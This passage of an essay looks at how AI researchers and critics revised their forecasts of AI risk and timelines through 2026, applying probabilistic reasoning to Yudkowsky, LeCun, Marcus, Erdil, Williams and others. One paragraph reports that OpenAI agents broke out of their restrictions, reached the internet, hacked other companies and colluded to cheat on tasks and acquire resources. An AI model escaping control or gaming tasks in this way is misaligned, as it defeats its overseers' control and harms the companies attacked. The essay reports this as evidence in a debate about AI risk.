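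Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, who had published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* ten years earlier, made a similar distinction. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand people. He was arguing that MIRI's older writings treated finding a usable description of human values as a serious obstacle in itself, and that developers now had such a description.

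Their underlying disagreement was about what MIRI had predicted, and MIRI had published no probabilities. Suppose MIRI's view gave a 40% chance that AI would understand human values as well as GPT-4 does while still too weak to be dangerous, and a more relaxed view gave 80%. GPT-4's understanding of human values would then favour the relaxed view by 2 to 1. If MIRI's view also gave 80%, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and nobody would need to change their mind.

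The ratio is unlikely to have been exactly 1. Carlsmith remembers overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept real-world evidence as a reason for concern but only abstract arguments as a reason for comfort. Carlsmith notes that evidence doesn't work that way. If MIRI's researchers would have been more worried had GPT-4 been hopeless at ethics, they should have been at least slightly less worried when it wasn't.

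Three years later, there is little doubt that AI systems can tell what people want. It is less clear whether they will act on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marking a year since the book of that name, describes how AI agents at OpenAI began breaking out of their restrictions in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The same agents could almost certainly have explained why their developers would object. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest in showing that their book was right, but the episode is what one would expect if an AI can know what people want without caring about it.

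Barnett's side also has evidence, since most AI systems behave well most of the time. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed on Patel's podcast about how reassuring that is. Barnett was right that one expected obstacle had largely disappeared, so someone who learned to worry from MIRI's early writings should be somewhat less worried. But the events of 2026 are evidence against going much further and treating AI's understanding of human values as a sign that it shares them.

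### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said on a podcast in January 2022 that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves whatever is on it. GPT-4 handled such questions easily the following year. LeCun kept his broader theory that AI needs a "world model", learned largely from video and other sensory data, before it can reason and plan as animals do. When he left Meta at the end of 2025, he started a company to build such systems, and he still considered language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI.

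He has had two reasons for not being alarmed, and the failed prediction affects only one of them. In 2024 he wrote that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, we need at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. That reason depends on today's methods being weak, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made it much less convincing. His other reason is that engineers will build goals and safeguards into AI from the start, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Exam scores aren't evidence about this second reason, but the behaviour of OpenAI's agents is, and it seems to count against it. He can fairly say that those agents were language models, which he has long called hard to control. Testing his view would require an AI system of the kind he recommends.

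Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is at least as critical of language models, but he worries about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. He argued that unreliable AI could do great harm if widely used, even if it wasn't very intelligent. His alarm never depended on AI getting much better, so fast progress gives him little reason to become more or less alarmed.

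In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explains why it doesn't change his outlook. Alpöge guided the work for months, and the proof relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Marcus argues that biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he says was also amazing but led to little else. He adds that in 2024 he predicted checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

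That prediction came true, but it doesn't favour Marcus over his opponents, because they also expected AI to succeed first in subjects where answers can be checked. In 2025 Marcus called Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". That mistake is much more informative, because the two men disagreed and Marcus was wrong about the subject where, by his own theory, AI had its best chance. His point about human guidance also applies less well to the Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's system had solved in 88 hours in September.

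Yudkowsky became more worried after the same proof. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more than any other mathematical result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to work on anything that can be tested, including attempts to improve AI. So he and Marcus broadly agree on why AI succeeded, but they disagree about whether AI research is more like mathematics or medicine, which also divides Patel and Wu.

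Carlsmith's rule applies well to a warning sign that people named in advance. Suppose that in 2025 someone saw an even chance of a proof by 2035, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it came and 4% if it didn't. Their estimate should already have been 17%, the average of the two. The proof would then raise it to 30%, or somewhat higher because it came nine years early. Someone who went from 4% to 30% when the proof came had been treating it as impossible.

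### Erdil and Williams

In spring 2025, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of around 2045 for AI to automate all remote work. On Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Because the two targets differ, it's unclear how much his forecast changed, but it changed much less than Patel's.

His reason is that he doubts there will be a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself for a long time with a fixed supply of computing power and outside data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance of it in the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Solving mathematics problems is fairly weak evidence about whether such a feedback loop would last, so it's reasonable that the results of 2026 didn't move Erdil far. METR's findings are more relevant, but they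 cover a period when computing power was growing too.

Because his estimate is 15%, he can consistently give at most a 30% chance that it will ever rise to Kokotajlo's 50%. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These are bold predictions for a sceptic. Because he already expects both, his timeline shouldn't shorten much if they come true, and if AI still can't do these things by 2028, he will have overestimated the pace of AI progress.

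Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about timing and about how well AI would treat people once it is much more powerful, so bringing Erdil's date forward to 2028 would not make him as alarmed as Kokotajlo. An observer who switched from Kokotajlo's view to Erdil's would lower the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029 from a little over 50% to between 10 and 20%, which both men agreed is still too high to ignore.

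The philosopher Dan Williams has no failed forecast of his own. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which starts from accepting that AI has advanced very fast. He accepts that the people he affectionately calls crazy seem to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics, and cites the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He doubts only their claims about speed and scale. He thinks AI may improve itself more slowly than they expect, superintelligence may be patchier and less powerful, and society may take longer to change.

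One of Williams's reasons is that a claim of the largest and fastest transformation in history deserves a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. That's sound, but it doesn't justify dismissing the claim. If an observer starts at 2% and thinks the events of 2026 were ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability rises to about 17%. Williams seems to accept this kind of conclusion. He says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

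His position fits the record better than LeCun's or Marcus's, but he published it two days after the Riemann proof, when he had nothing to lose by conceding the record. Erdil's version is easier to test. Someone would have to turn Williams's scepticism into a forecast, for example of how much AI will be speeding up AI research by the end of 2028, to show that it is better than Patel's new view and not just harder to refute.

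### The people nobody hears about

These nine people are a poor guide to how experts respond when AI surprises them. News outlets report it when a famous scientist becomes frightened, but usually not when one is unmoved. Suppose AI surprises 1,000 experts, of whom 100 become more alarmed, 100 become less alarmed and 800 don't change. If half of those who became more alarmed say so in public, along with a tenth of those who became less alarmed and one in a hundred of those who didn't change, an observer will hear from 50, 10 and 8 people respectively. Nearly three-quarters of the people the observer hears from will have become more alarmed, compared with one in ten of all 1,000 experts.

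Those numbers are invented, but the silent group includes real people. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey that Todd cites were wrong about mathematics by many years, and few have publicly explained how the miss affected their view of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this selection by asking the same panel the same questions each year, though a repeated question about catastrophe would be more useful here than the one about AI's importance.

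The well-known cases also influence each other. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that he was already shortening his timelines when Christiano's interview pushed him further. Christiano gave that interview to Patel, three days after Patel published an essay on his own change of mind. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, had helped Patel with the essay. Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all relied on the same METR report. The four or five seemingly separate changes of mind in November 2026 probably reflect one report, one run of mathematical results and a group of people who talk to each other.

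The same experts may change their minds again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecast AGI timelines shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning systems in late 2024, lengthened during 2025 and suddenly shortened again in early 2026. One such swing is consistent with good reasoning. A reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out how likely it is that a good reasoner's estimate will keep moving between 20% and 30%. By that method, the chance of the estimate moving from one to the other and back is at most 58%, and the chance of it doing so ten times in a row is at most half a percent. An observer who defers to experts whose estimates swing this much would do better to average what they have said over the past year or two than to adopt their latest estimate.
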